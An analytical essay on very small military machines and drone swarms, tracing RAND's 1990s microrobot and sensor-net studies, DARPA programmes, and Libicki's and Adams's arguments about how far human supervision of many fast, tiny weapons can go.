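# Very small and cheap military machines, swarms, and the limits of human supervision

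## What very small military machines are and what supervising them involves

The U.S. Air Force's *MQ-9 Reaper* fact sheet lists two crew members for this remotely piloted aircraft, a pilot who controls it and commands the mission and a sensor operator who also guides its weapons. The Reaper has a wingspan of 20 metres and weighs 2.2 tonnes empty. Four of them, with a ground station and a satellite link, cost $56.5 million in 2011 dollars, or about $14 million apiece. In March 2026 Chinese state television showed a system named Atlas, in which a vehicle on a test range launched fixed-wing drones, one every three seconds. The broadcast, CCTV's *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026), reported that a single operator can control up to 96 drones, twice the 48 that one vehicle carries. That figure comes from a state broadcaster's coverage of a demonstration, and it does not show how closely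 one person could watch 96 drones.

Very small and cheap military machines range from sensors on a chip to drones that a soldier can carry in one hand. An army can afford to buy large numbers of them and lose many, but such large numbers are hard to supervise. George Mason University's *The new art of herding robots* (2026) describes human attention as the new bottleneck. Cameron Nowzari, a roboticist there, wants one or two people to manage hundreds of robots, since a pilot for every robot would defeat the purpose. Some analysts go further and argue that war is leaving "human space", the range of speed, size, number and complexity within which people can perceive and direct events.

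### Tiny parts and tiny machines

MEMS, short for micro-electro-mechanical systems, are devices with moving or sensing parts from micrometres to a few millimetres in size. Brendley and Steeb (1993), in *Military Applications of Microelectromechanical Systems*, a study from the RAND research institute, explained that engineers often make them by adapting chip-making methods. They etch silicon into very fine, mostly flat structures to form motors, gears and sensors instead of transistors. In one common process, the maker lays down a temporary layer, builds the part on top and then dissolves the layer so the part can move. Another process cuts the shape into the silicon wafer itself. Like chips, the devices are cheap because one wafer holds many copies and the maker etches them all together.

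A tiny part and a tiny machine are different things, though people often confuse them. An accelerometer, for example, is a part that typically has a minute weight hanging on silicon springs and a circuit that measures how far the weight shifts when the chip tilts or speeds up. A drone's flight computer reads such sensors many times a second and adjusts the motors to keep the aircraft steady. The drone itself may be as long as a forearm. A complete millimetre-sized machine is much harder to build, because the power supply, motor, sensor, computer and radio must all fit into the same few millimetres.

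Brendley and Steeb reported that MEMS (microelectromechanical systems) had shown the most commercial promise as sensors. They also expected that manufacturers might one day mass-produce whole systems of a few millimetres at low cost. The sensors alone are enough to make a hand-held drone cheap. If MEMS helped small drones spread, it was therefore by supplying parts, and the drones are no evidence that anyone can build a useful robot the size of a gnat.

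GAO's *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023), a briefing from the audit office of the US Congress, uses the word "drone" for aircraft ranging from an inch long to more than 130 feet in wingspan. Three classes at the small end of that range are relevant here.

| Class | Size | Weight | Endurance | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete millimetre-scale machine | A few millimetres | Tens of milligrams | No typical figure; power is the main constraint | No established market price |
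| Micro air vehicle (US goals, 1998) | Up to 15 centimetres in any dimension | Under 57 grams | 20 minutes to 2 hours | Under $1,000 |
| FPV drone | Roughly 20 to 40 centimetres across | Roughly 1 to 5 kilograms, loaded | Roughly 10 to 20 minutes | Typically several hundred dollars |

The weight in the top row is calculated for a solid cube of silicon three millimetres on a side, which weighs about 63 milligrams. The middle row lists goals. Wilson (1998) reported in *Insect-size aircraft of the future may revolutionize reconnaissance* that DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, wanted a craft that could carry a payload of less than an ounce as far as six miles. FPV ("first-person view") drones, which a pilot steers through the onboard camera and often flies into the target, already exist in great numbers. Their figures are only orders of magnitude because builders vary the frame,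 battery and load. A loaded FPV drone can weigh tens of thousands of times as much as a millimetre-scale machine, so evidence about one seldom applies to the other.

### Mass, swarms and where the coordination happens

Mass means using large numbers of machines together, whether or not they coordinate. A swarm is a group of machines that coordinate, so that a person can command the group rather than each member. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, also distinguishes a swarm from a large number of systems.

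Definitions of a drone swarm vary. GAO uses the term swarm technology wherever at least three drones work together with limited human attention, and it counts preprogrammed flight paths among the methods of control. *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet* (Bates and Quick, 2025) uses a much narrower definition. It excludes drone light shows, groups that follow a leader drone, and a hundred drones under one operator, and it reports finding no true swarm anywhere. It describes two imaginary fleets of 500 drones and counts only the second as a swarm. In the first, each drone attacks a nearby enemy while the formation follows a script from a single operator. In the second, the drones decide among themselves which drone takes which target, one for each, and continue when jamming cuts them off from headquarters.

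Bates runs a company that licenses software for such distributed systems, so a strict definition suits the business. The engineering point is still sound, because a fleet with one controller fails when that controller fails. But a person's workload depends on whether they command the group as a whole or each machine in it, and one person can already command a group as a whole if its drones follow a leader drone. Most of what people now call swarming is of this looser kind. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary from a British defence institute, prefers the plainer label "single operator, multi-platform".

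Coordination can be central or distributed. If ten drones are to be matched to ten targets under central coordination, every drone sends its position and sensor data to one planner, which may be a computer on the ground or in one of the aircraft. The planner then assigns each drone a target. *Commanding the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) placed this at one end of a scale. Next comes a hierarchy, in which "squad" controllers each direct a few machines and answer to a controller above them. Further along, the drones decide among themselves by voting or by auction. In an auction, each drone might broadcast its distance to a target as a bid, and the nearest takes the job. At the far end, the drones exchange no messages, and each reacts to what its neighbours do, like birds in a flock.

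A Russian attack drone, the V2U, comes close to that far end. According to *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an Economist article published in The Straits Times, each V2U has wings of a different colour, which determines its place in the queue for targets. If the second drone's camera shows that the first has missed, the second takes over the target. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may jump the queue, and the drones behind it may follow.

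A central planner can reach a good solution quickly, but it needs a lot of bandwidth. Distributed groups keep working when an enemy jams the radio, though agreement may take several rounds, and Scharre warned that people would find their specific actions harder to predict. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli added that one reason is the lack of a general method for explaining how rules for single robots produce the behaviour of the group. A swarm that can operate without its link to headquarters can also keep going when a supervisor there tries to call it off.

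### What a supervisor has to do

To supervise is to do several jobs at once, and software takes over some of them more easily than others.

The operator has to know where the machines are. In 2023 GAO still described tracking the positions of many drones outside controlled settings as a significant challenge. Jamming makes this harder because it can cut off a drone's satellite navigation. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a working solution that frontline units use to carry cargo. The operator marks an area on a map, and the software calculates collision-free routes for the whole group. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS, and the operator sees them all in a single interface.

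Then somebody has to check what the machines have identified. In the Chinese demonstration, the software picked out one of three similar-looking targets as the command vehicle. To confirm such a choice, a person needs a usable picture and enough time to compare the target with the others. With a large group, software filters the picture before the operator sees it. Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm* describes an operator in a virtual-reality headset who assigned missions to a group of 130 robots and saw what the group had scouted, but gave no orders to individual machines. Such an operator can correct only the mistakes that the software shows. The headset also hid the operator's surroundings, which is dangerous near a front line.

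The third job is to approve an attack or stop it. The usual distinction is between a person in the loop, who must approve each engagement (one attack on one target), and a person on the loop, who can stop an attack that would otherwise proceed. Both arrangements can use the same drone, screen and operator, but the outcomes differ when the operator is busy elsewhere. With an operator in the loop, the machine doesn't attack and the target may escape, while with an operator on the loop, the attack goes ahead.

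Official vocabulary only partly matches these terms. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. American policy rests on the U.S. Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The Federation of American Scientists quoted the earlier version's core definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The directive's "semi-autonomous" weapons attack only what an operator has selected, which is close to having a person in the loop. Its "operator-supervised" weapons select targets themselves, but an operator can halt them, so this category is close to having a person on the loop.

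The fit is loose because an operator may select either a single target or a specific group of targets, so one selection can cover several engagements. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says people routinely confuse the categories. The wording may also change, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

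Last, the operator has to learn what the strike did. A one-way drone destroys its own camera on impact, so another machine or a person has to check the result. RUSI expects this need to remain when one operator attacks with many drones, and says the check would ideally use high-definition video. The links that carry such video can degrade suddenly after a few kilometres, although newer equipment reaches ten kilometres or more. Without a report, the operator cannot tell whether to send another drone or whether the first one hit the wrong thing.

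Scharre suggested that these tasks could be split among controllers, with one monitoring the health of the vehicles, a second setting goals and a third approving the use of force. A count of operators, such as "one operator, 96 drones", also leaves out most of the people involved. Even the smallest drone can take up to six people to control and maintain, according to The Straits Times, unless it flies a preprogrammed path. RUSI lists drivers, engineers and specialists in communications, electronic warfare and bomb assembly supporting each Ukrainian operator.

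### Four quantities

Whether a person can keep up depends on the number of machines, how often each needs a decision, how long a decision takes, and how much time is available before the decision comes too late. The first three multiply into a workload:

workload = number of machines × decisions per machine per minute × minutes per decision

Suppose an operator supervises 20 drones, each drone needs a decision every ten minutes, and each decision takes 20 seconds. The workload is 20 × 1/10 × 1/3, or about 0.67, so the operator is busy two thirds of the time. With 40 drones the workload rises to 1.33, and unanswered requests pile up for as long as the mission lasts. Researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of machines one operator can manage at an acceptable level of performance.

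The fourth quantity matters because requests arrive in bunches. If five of the 20 drones need an answer at the same moment, the last one waits 100 seconds. If only 60 seconds are available, the operator answers three in time and misses two, even though the average workload looks manageable.

At the Chinese launch rate of one drone every three seconds, 48 drones leave the vehicle in 141 seconds. If they reached 48 separate targets at the same spacing and a person needed ten seconds to approve each attack, that person would have finished 14 approvals when the last drone arrived. The Ukrainian cargo system has a similar but less severe limit. Its operator takes manual control only in the final minutes of each flight, but if that takes three minutes per drone, one person can complete at most 20 deliveries an hour, however many aircraft the software can route.

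Designers can work on any of the four. Pasika, a Ukrainian control system that The Straits Times describes, has drones circle over a chosen area until the operator assigns targets, which gives the operator more time to decide, up to the limit of the batteries. A better picture on the screen can shorten each decision. Letting one approval cover a whole group reduces the operator's work the most. It turns 48 decisions into one, but it also gives the operator less opportunity to notice that one of the targets is a mistake.

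## The first plans for military micromachines, 1991 to 1997

The idea of replacing one expensive machine with many tiny ones began in robotics laboratories. *Fine Grained Robotics* (Flynn and Barrett 1991), an MIT working paper, proposed "gnat robots", very simple machines that would be cheap to mass-produce and solve problems together, as ants and termites do. Keith Brendley and Randall Steeb at RAND were already studying what such devices might do in war. They finished most of their research in December 1991 and published it in 1993. Their largest scheme needed about a billion devices, roughly ten million times as many as the 96 drones in the Chinese demonstration.

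### Five proposals and the case for disposable machines

Brendley and Steeb sketched five military systems that only MEMS would make possible, then discussed them with leading American MEMS researchers, most of them professors. Few of the researchers had thought much about military systems. None of them called any of the five impossible, and rough calculations revealed no basic physical barrier. This is weak evidence that the systems could be built, and Brendley and Steeb cautioned that it did not make them inevitable. They did not rigorously test whether the five systems would do their jobs better than the alternatives.

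They ranked the proposals from easiest to hardest. The easiest was a chemical-warfare alarm for each soldier, as small as a button and cheap enough to throw away. The middle two were tiny reflectors scattered over a vehicle to identify it to friendly forces, and "active surfaces" whose many small moving parts could change a vehicle's camouflage or the airflow over a rotor blade. The two hardest were a net of sensors spread across a battlefield and a microrobot that would disable enemy electronics.

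The argument for disposable devices was that chip-style production would make each copy cheap, so an army could scatter far more than it needed and neighbouring devices could take over from any that failed. Their small size would hide them from the enemy and let one shell or aircraft carry thousands. Cheap production was the weak step in this argument. Chip methods had made sensors cheap, but Brendley and Steeb reported that few researchers expected anyone to build complete devices soon.

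Almost all the interviewees thought the field needed a compelling application. Some feared that American interest would fade within a couple of years without one, and several cited artificial intelligence as a field whose repeated promises were rarely met. Brendley and Steeb worried instead that another country might well build such weapons first, because they estimated that Japan would spend $150 million to $200 million on MEMS in 1992 and the United States $15 million to $20 million.

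### The sensor net

In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft had trouble finding Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers. Brendley and Steeb wanted to watch key terrain continuously instead of searching it from the air. An uncrewed aircraft would scatter millimetre-scale devices that could sense heat, sound, magnetic fields or chemicals. Each device would turn itself so that its corner cube, three mirrors at right angles, faced the sky.

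A corner cube reflects light back to its source over a wide range of angles. One aircraft would sweep the ground with a laser and record where each device lay. A second aircraft would later shine a laser on the devices, and each would transmit its stored data by switching its reflection on and off. The device needs very little power to communicate because the aircraft supplies the light. Since the light returns to its source, a listener off to one side receives almost nothing.

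Robert Zwirn, who wrote the study's appendix on these reflectors, worked out how strongly a cube would stand out from the ground around it:

signal ÷ background = 1.055 × D⁴ ÷ (P² × λ²)

Here D is the width of the cube, P is the width of the patch of lit ground whose reflected light competes with the cube's, and λ is the wavelength of the light. With green light, a 5-centimetre patch and a required ratio of 10, the cube must be at least 0.28 millimetres wide. The signal grows as the fourth power of the cube's width because a wider cube both catches more light and returns it in a tighter beam. Halving the width therefore cuts the signal to a sixteenth, making it weaker than the light from the ground.

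Zwirn calculated the study's figure for laser power, less than 30 milliwatts from a kilometre up, using a cube 2.26 centimetres wide, several times wider than the whole device. The fourth-power rule applies here too, so a 3-millimetre cube under the same beam would need about 70 watts. The method was physically sound, and a narrower beam would need less power, but the aircraft would then take longer to search the same ground.

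Brendley and Steeb compared their net with REMBASS, the Remotely Monitored Battlefield Area Sensor System, whose predecessor American forces had used in Vietnam. A REMBASS sensor was about 20 centimetres long and weighed about 3 kilograms. A 155-millimetre artillery shell could carry one REMBASS sensor or thousands of MEMS devices. Soldiers with binoculars could spot a REMBASS sensor in the open from up to 200 metres away, while a 3-millimetre device would be practically invisible. Users also had to place REMBASS sensors carefully, checking lines of sight and recording each position, so units mostly kept them for guarding perimeters and almost never used them in training exercises.

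These are good reasons to want something smaller, but the comparison is unfair because it weighs the known faults of equipment in service against the expected advantages of a device that nobody had built. Counting devices per shell also overstates the advantage of small ones. A tiny sensor may detect a target only from a few metres away, so many of the thousands in a shell would be needed to cover the same ground as one larger sensor.

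### A billion microrobots

The electronics-disabling microrobot would move to a target, get inside and damage it. Brendley and Steeb assumed it would work almost completely on its own, which they called a giant leap beyond the technology of the time. To estimate how many an army would need, they imagined a region 100 kilometres square containing 50 target areas, each 300 metres square. In this scenario, a device could travel tens of metres, and 15 to 20 had to be within reach of any target.

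They concluded that seeding the whole region would take about one billion devices. Seeding only the roads, spaced 5 kilometres apart, would take about 13 million, and seeding only the 50 target areas "to the same level" would take 20,000.

The figure of 20,000 devices for the target areas does not follow from the figure of a billion for the whole region. The region covers 10 billion square metres, so a billion devices is one for every 10 square metres. At that density the target areas, which total 4.5 million square metres, would need 450,000 devices, more than 22 times the published number. Twenty thousand devices would give only one for every 225 square metres.

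The figure of a billion devices looks too high, while the 20,000 agrees with the stated assumptions, including the one about movement. At one device per 225 square metres, the density behind the 20,000, 15 to 20 devices lie within about 35 metres of any point, which fits a machine able to travel tens of metres. At one per 10 square metres, the density behind the billion, the same number lies within 7 or 8 metres. The whole region would need about 44 million devices at the sparser density. The road figure seems to assume the denser spacing. A grid of roads every 5 kilometres is about 4,000 kilometres long, and 13 million devices at that spacing would cover a strip some 33 metres wide along it. This is a guess at the method, since Brendley and Steeb gave no strip width.

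Aiming at known targets cuts the number of devices by a factor of about 2,200, not the 50,000 that the published figures imply.

The table adds two calculations. The weights are based on the study's example, a flat piece of silicon 3 millimetres square weighing 1.08 milligrams, and leave out the canisters that would deliver it. The last column is based on one person checking each device once, for ten seconds, without a break.

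| Area seeded | Devices | Weight of bare devices | One check of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole region, published figure | 1 billion | 1.1 tonnes | 317 years |
| Whole region, one per 225 square metres | 44 million | 48 kilograms | 14 years |
| Roads, published figure | 13 million | 14 kilograms | 4 years |
| Target areas, one per 10 square metres | 450,000 | 490 grams | 52 days |
| Target areas, published figure | 20,000 | 22 grams | 56 hours |

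The idea was attractive because, on paper, enough microrobots for 50 targets weigh about as much as a letter. The last column rules out individual supervision for all but the smallest plan. Brendley and Steeb expected an aircraft to need four to five hours to seed the 50 areas. Even if every device could send back something worth looking at, checking each one once in five hours would take a dozen people for 20,000 devices and 250 people for 450,000.

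A person could realistically decide only which areas to seed and when. That is 50 decisions, each covering 400 devices by the published figure or 9,000 at the denser spacing. After that, each device would operate on its own. Its sensors would look for electronics at a range of metres, and an ambulance contains electronics too. Brendley and Steeb did not discuss how anyone would supervise the microrobots or call them back. The defence analyst Martin Libicki was soon writing in much broader terms about battlefields full of small sensors and weapons.

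### RAND's own doubts

Brendley and Steeb acknowledged the weaknesses of their last proposal. A single microdevice can do very little, so the devices must either gather in great masses or find a small part the target cannot do without. Gathering in masses again requires enormous numbers of devices, while finding the right part requires good navigation from a machine with almost no room for a computer or a power supply.

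In the study's calculations, movement looked manageable, since a thousand hops, each two metres high, would use fuel equal to only 2.4 percent of the device's weight. That figure leaves out the sensing and computing needed to choose where to hop. Brendley and Steeb pointed out that insects already navigate, move and power themselves, and they considered fitting electronics to live insects instead. They conceded that this might prove infeasible, and that attaching devices to insects one at a time would give up the advantage of mass production. DARPA's *Controlled Biological Systems* (1997) later also sought research that drew on the ways living things sense and move.

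Accurate delivery was a more basic problem. Unless something carries the microrobots to within a few metres of the target, an attack needs unreasonably many of them. An army that can deliver them that accurately can usually deliver an ordinary warhead, and Brendley and Steeb found it hard to see how the microrobots would do better on a battlefield. They saw more promise in using microrobots to disable a country's infrastructure with little loss of life. They also thought such a weapon would suit terrorists, and recommended that the United States at least watch the field and be ready to develop countermeasures.

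### The Fly and the Wasp

Between October and December 1992, RAND ran a workshop for DARPA where it could test these ideas on a larger group of 93 participants. *Future Technology-Driven Revolutions in Military Operations* (Hundley and Gritton, 1994) reported the results. Brendley and Steeb took part, so the workshop was not an independent review, but it also brought in military officers and specialists in batteries, robotics and microfabrication. One outside specialist was Kristofer Pister, who later led the Smart Dust project on tiny wireless sensors.

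The participants divided the subject into two kinds of vehicle. The "Fly on the Wall" would be the size of a fly and carry sensors to watch the enemy. The "Wasp" would be a similar vehicle that could also disable equipment.

One group worked out an energy budget for the Fly, a vehicle one centimetre long and weighing one gram, with a third of that weight in its battery. They estimated that it would need 30 milliwatts to hover and 45 to fly. A battery that matched the best results from experimental thin-film lithium batteries, 1.6 megajoules per kilogram, would hold about 530 joules, enough to hover for 4.9 hours, or to fly for 3.3 hours and cover 80 kilometres.

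Hundley and Gritton presented this calculation as proof that useful range was possible, not as a design. The battery figure was the top of a range, and the bottom value, half as large, would halve every result. The group also expected sensing, navigation and control to need about as little power as the radio, which they put at a few millionths of a watt. That was very optimistic, because the Fly was supposed to carry a satellite-navigation receiver, and even modern receiver chips draw milliwatts, a thousand times more than the radio estimate. The calculation shows that a one-gram machine could carry enough energy to fly somewhere, but not whether it could also find its way and do anything useful on arrival.

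The participants expected to use hundreds or thousands of Flies at a time, and in many of their concepts larger "mother" vehicles would release the Flies and relay their signals. Hundley and Gritton listed managing such a network among the key challenges, along with making the Flies affordable and getting them into position. Each sensor would see only a small part of the area, and nobody would know exactly where many of them were, so software would have to combine the reports before a person could make sense of them. The plans therefore included the problem of supervision, but only for machines used for surveillance.

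Participants doubted the value of the Wasp, because if Flies could already locate a target, sending its coordinates to a guided munition would be a much surer way to destroy it. They also could not settle how much a Wasp might carry, because they were using insects as a guide, and a beetle can weigh ten to nearly a hundred times as much as a dragonfly with similar wings. Whatever the weight, so small a charge could only start some destructive process inside the target, such as an electrical short, and it might fail to do that. Hundley and Gritton recorded "a considerable loss of enthusiasm" and concluded that nobody had made a compelling case for weapons of this size. This was the most thorough discussion of armed micromachines in these years, and participants' objections were as much military as technical. Some interest remained, and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The application of microrobotics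 in warfare*, the final report of a one-year theoretical study, still includes electrical, mechanical and chemical "disrupters" among the possible payloads.

### Components first, then a call for robots

By 1995 the Pentagon was funding components rather than complete micromachines. The Department of Defense's *Microelectromechanical Systems Opportunities* lists twelve military uses for MEMS, nearly all as parts of larger equipment. It includes versions of four of RAND's five proposals (chemical detectors, identification of friendly vehicles, active surfaces and scattered sensors) but omits the microrobot.

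The Pentagon made this choice largely for economic reasons. Carmakers were already buying MEMS sensors in bulk, including nearly five million accelerometers for the airbags of 1994 vehicles, and the Pentagon hoped to benefit from the same production lines. It estimated that a $30,000 missile contained about $1,000 worth of conventional accelerometers and gyroscopes, which a $20 MEMS device could replace. It also projected that simple MEMS guidance would cut the number of artillery rounds needed for an even chance of hitting a target from 110 to 9, though it admitted that MEMS gyroscopes were still unreliable. Even so, MEMS parts could improve weapons that already had an engine, a power supply and a crew, while a microrobot would have to provide all of these functions itself.

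The Department expected a market for several million scattered sensors at $1 to $10 each. It thought a small unit could easily manage the dozen or fewer sensors needed to guard its perimeter. Large networks were the hardest case, and their data would need processing in advance "to avoid over-loading decision makers". The planned budget for all MEMS research rose from $25 million in 1995 to $75 million in 1998.

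DARPA returned to complete machines in 1997. Its *Mobile Robot Platforms* (1997), a request for information published in June, describes a possible programme in which "tens to hundreds" of robots would work as teams in tactical operations. The agency wanted designs that already worked, between 5 and 60 centimetres in size, and asked what they would cost in lots of up to 100. In August, *Distributed Robotics* (1997) invited more radical proposals for robots under 5 centimetres, for which DARPA had about $25 million to spend over three years. Separate calls that year covered micro air vehicles and MEMS components.

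Plans had become less ambitious since 1991. RAND's microrobot was 3 millimetres across, and the proposed numbers ranged from thousands to a billion. The workshop's Fly was a centimetre long, and an operation might use thousands. Designers could still use ordinary parts in a 5-centimetre robot. According to Scientific American, a team at Carnegie Mellon University built about a dozen robots of that size with off-the-shelf components for sensing and processing. People might also hope to direct a few hundred such machines, at least in groups. DARPA asked for new kinds of control interface and for "layered intelligence", in which the system as a whole, rather than each robot, makes some of the decisions.

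*MEMS in robotics* (Markus, 1997), a message to an online forum for MEMS researchers, quotes more of the call, which lists human control of the robots among the chief technical challenges, along with locomotion, low-power electronics and energy. Power was enough of an obstacle that DARPA also cited the robotics programme as an example of where energy-harvesting research might help.

The programme's manager, Dick Urban, had hoped that MEMS researchers would propose new ways to shrink and integrate robots. Markus, who directed a MEMS applications centre, reported that they had submitted few proposals, if any, and admitted to skipping anything "robotic" when reading announcements of such programmes.

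## The argument that war would outgrow human direction, 1994 to 2015

While the Pentagon was settling for components, the military affairs writers Martin Libicki and Thomas K. Adams looked much further ahead. Both expected computing power to become extremely cheap and small machines to fill the battlefield, but they disagreed about how much people would still decide.

### The Mesh and the fire ants

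Libicki (1994), in *The Small and the Many*, started from the 1991 Gulf War. Guided weapons could by then hit almost anything whose position was known, so the harder job was finding targets. Libicki expected cheap chips to favour the side searching for them. A tank or an aircraft hides by suppressing its heat, noise and radar reflections, and each further reduction is harder than the last. But the cost of collecting and combining faint signals falls with the price of chips.

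Libicki called the resulting net of sensors the Mesh. At first it would consist largely of satellites, radar aircraft and drones. But a radar aircraft is big and slow, and it reveals its position whenever it transmits. Once the enemy also has guided weapons, Libicki argued, the Mesh must consist of millions of small objects, so cheap that destroying them costs too much. He named this stage "fire-ant warfare".

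Libicki's typical sensor was a stack the size of a penny, with a solar cell or optical sensor on top, then a chip, a battery and a transmitter, and an anchor underneath. He expected weapons to become cheaper but stay larger, about the size of a Coke bottle, because he didn't think engines and warheads would shrink much. Guidance and control made up as much as 90 percent of a guided weapon's cost, and a weapon that receives the target's position from the Mesh can do without much of that equipment. An attacker could then afford to fire many at once. Libicki also imagined some sensors that would crawl up to a tank and jam its electronics, much like RAND's microrobots, but his argument doesn't depend on them.

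### Why the sensors must filter their own data

A Mesh cannot send everything it senses to headquarters, because radio spectrum and battery life are both scarce. Libicki estimated that a raw high-definition picture needs 800 megahertz of bandwidth and a compressed one needs 20. At 20 megahertz each, the entire radio spectrum up to 300 gigahertz would carry 15,000 pictures at once in any one place. Sensors far apart can reuse the same frequencies, and modern compression needs much less bandwidth, but Libicki was writing about millions of sensors. Most of the spectrum is at higher frequencies, which also drain a battery faster.

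He concluded that sensors could limit their reports to anomalies. Each would compare its readings with stored patterns and pass on anything unusual to a nearby node. The node would combine reports from several sensors, perhaps of a sound, a heat source and a trace of exhaust, and estimate what had caused them. Higher nodes would do the same for wider areas. The top nodes would report to people, or directly to the units controlling the weapons.

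This filtering can greatly reduce the number of false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that a million sensors each raise one false alarm a day, at random. Without filtering, headquarters would receive nearly 12 a second. If a node passed on an alarm only when at least one of ten neighbouring sensors had also raised one in the past minute, the rate would drop to about five a minute. If it required at least two of the ten, the rate would be about one an hour, which a person could easily check.

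This works only if the sensors make their mistakes independently, but a good decoy fools all the neighbours at once and for the same reason. Libicki called such deception the Achilles heel of any information system. He also thought an enemy might flood a few nodes with data until they dropped something important. Jamming worried him less, since a transmitter strong enough to drown out sensors in every direction would be an obvious target. The filtering solves the problem of volume but makes reports harder to check, because by the time one reaches a person, the software has discarded most of the evidence they could test it against.

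### Libicki on human control

Libicki accepted that designers could remove people from many or all decisions. But he wrote that "a technology which permits less human oversight need not compel it", and noted that some weapons already acted without human approval. Most mines explode with nobody watching, and a ship's close-in defences choose their own targets once the crew switches them on. He asked how a cruise missile that hunts for a target differs from a ballistic missile, which also leaves human control at launch.

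One difference is that whoever launches the ballistic missile has already chosen its target. Mines are a closer precedent for the hunting missile, but not a reassuring one, because a mine can kill a farmer years after the soldiers who laid it have gone home. Ship defences support Libicki's argument better, because a crew turns them on when it expects an attack, usually over open water, and can turn them off again.

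Libicki also relied on built-in stopping points. A conventional weapon system makes its decisions one after another, so a designer can make it halt at any stage where the answer is doubtful. He thought enough of these "if-maybe-then-stop locks" would limit the risk however complex the software became. The locks help with doubts the designer foresaw, but not when the software is confidently wrong. An enemy can also exploit them by deliberately creating doubt, such as by making tanks look a little like ambulances. An army that keeps losing targets this way will be tempted to loosen the locks.

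Libicki worried more about the decision to go to war. The United States had needed several months to deploy to the Gulf, but a large transport aircraft could lay a Mesh in several hours. Leaders might do so before they had thought through the commitment. If two hostile states raced to lay Meshes over disputed land, the result might resemble the railway mobilisations of 1914. The fighting itself might slow down, because an attacker would have to advance slowly and probe the Mesh for weak spots.

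### How Adams arrived at "human space"

Adams, a retired US Army lieutenant colonel, developed his view over three articles in *Parameters*, the quarterly of the US Army War College. Adams (1998), in *Radical Destabilizing Effects of New Technologies*, predicted that computing, biotechnology and nanotechnology would reinforce one another until nobody could guess what came next. He expected the main consequence to be that power would spread, including to criminals, militias and hackers. He complained that people misapplied the word "nanotechnology" to micromachines, when it meant devices smaller than bacteria. His most dramatic forecast, of tiny devices that could manufacture almost anything, therefore does not concern MEMS.

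In *The Real Military Revolution*, Adams (2000) discussed the Army's plan to give every soldier a networked computer. He drew on complexity theory, which studies how order arises among many interacting parts without a leader. His main example was a simulation in which each bird avoids getting too close to anything, matches its neighbours' speed and direction, and heads for the middle of the group around it. The birds form a flock and flow around obstacles, though none of the rules refers to a flock. Adams expected networked soldiers to organise themselves similarly, whether or not their generals wanted it.

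Robots would speed this up. Adams imagined a single squad running its own ground and air robots, which would send back dozens or even hundreds of sets of information. He warned that trying to combine it all at platoon level could be disastrous, and described centralised control as "someplace between difficult and impossible". In this article he assigned the decisions to squads and individual soldiers, and a year later he assigned them to machines.

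In *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, Adams (2001) borrowed the defence writer Robert Bunker's term "human space", meaning the traditional battlespace that people can perceive with their own senses. Bunker had already told the Army in *Advanced Battlespace and Cybermaneuver Concepts* (1996) that its three-dimensional picture of the battlefield was probably out of date. Adams thought war had begun to leave human space with radar, when crews started firing at green blips on a screen. Cruise missiles came later, as did the Phalanx, a naval gun that can search for, track and shoot at an incoming missile on its own.

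He saw a Senate committee's decision in 2000 as a long step in the same direction. The committee added $246.3 million for uncrewed combat systems. It wanted a third of deep-strike aircraft to fly without pilots within ten years, and a third of ground combat vehicles to operate without crews within 15. The armed forces met neither goal.

By this definition, war left human space in the 1940s, and people went on directing it. A radar operator cannot see the enemy aircraft but can still decide whether to fire at it. Leaving the range of the senses is therefore not enough for Adams's conclusion. He also needed to show that people could no longer direct what they perceived through instruments, and for that he relied on further premises. Set out in order, the argument is:

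1. New weapons will act too fast for people to respond.
2. They will be too small for people to direct.
3. They will be too numerous.
4. Together they will create an environment too complex for people to follow.
5. Their sensors will produce more data than people can absorb.
6. An army that keeps people in charge anyway will lose to one that doesn't.

The conclusion is that machines will make more and more of the decisions in combat, "increasingly without meaningful human intervention". Aviation Week reported that phrase in December 2001, in an article that I. M. Esperto (2001) reposted on a pilots' forum. According to the article, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, insisted that technology could equip a warrior but not replace one. Adams answered that the difference between a machine that assists with an attack decision and one that makes it "is a matter of programming".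 This is true in a limited sense, because a mine needs hardly any programming to "decide", but programming a machine to decide well is much harder.

### Which premises depend on size, number or speed

The speed premise is the best supported, and it has little to do with small machines. The Phalanx, a ship's defensive gun, weighs about six tonnes. An anti-ship missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last two kilometres in under seven seconds, so even a single missile is too fast for a crew that must identify it and approve each shot.

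Adams's weapons were supposed to be both too fast and too small for people to direct, but very small machines tend to be slow. The Fly from RAND's 1992 workshop would have flown at about 24 kilometres an hour. At that speed it would need five minutes to travel two kilometres, which is plenty of time for a person to make one decision. But if 200 Flies set off together, a person would have only 1.5 seconds to decide about each.

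Small size makes supervision harder mainly by limiting communication. A person can direct a device of any size if it can report what it senses and receive orders, but a tiny device has little energy for a radio. Adams anticipated a molecular computer the size of a grain of salt with the power of 100 personal computers. If radios and batteries did not shrink with it, such a computer would make supervision harder, because the device could make complicated choices without reporting them. Heavy jamming creates the same problem for a full-sized drone.

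The premise about numbers holds if each machine needs regular attention. Lee reported in *Emerging challenges in cognitive ergonomics*, an article from the same period, that research had so far covered people controlling between two and ten software or robotic agents. If each person controlled ten, Libicki's million devices would need 100,000 operators. However, most of a million sensors need no direction once they are in place, just as nobody directs each mine in a minefield. Most of the workload comes from devices that move or attack.

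Adams's 2000 article points to another solution, which is to spread the work among more people. If headquarters cannot handle the robots' data, squads may be able to. This fails only when there are too many machines for even the squads to manage, or when the machines act too fast for anyone to manage. The premises about complexity and data overload alone therefore support decentralised command just as well as they support autonomous weapons.

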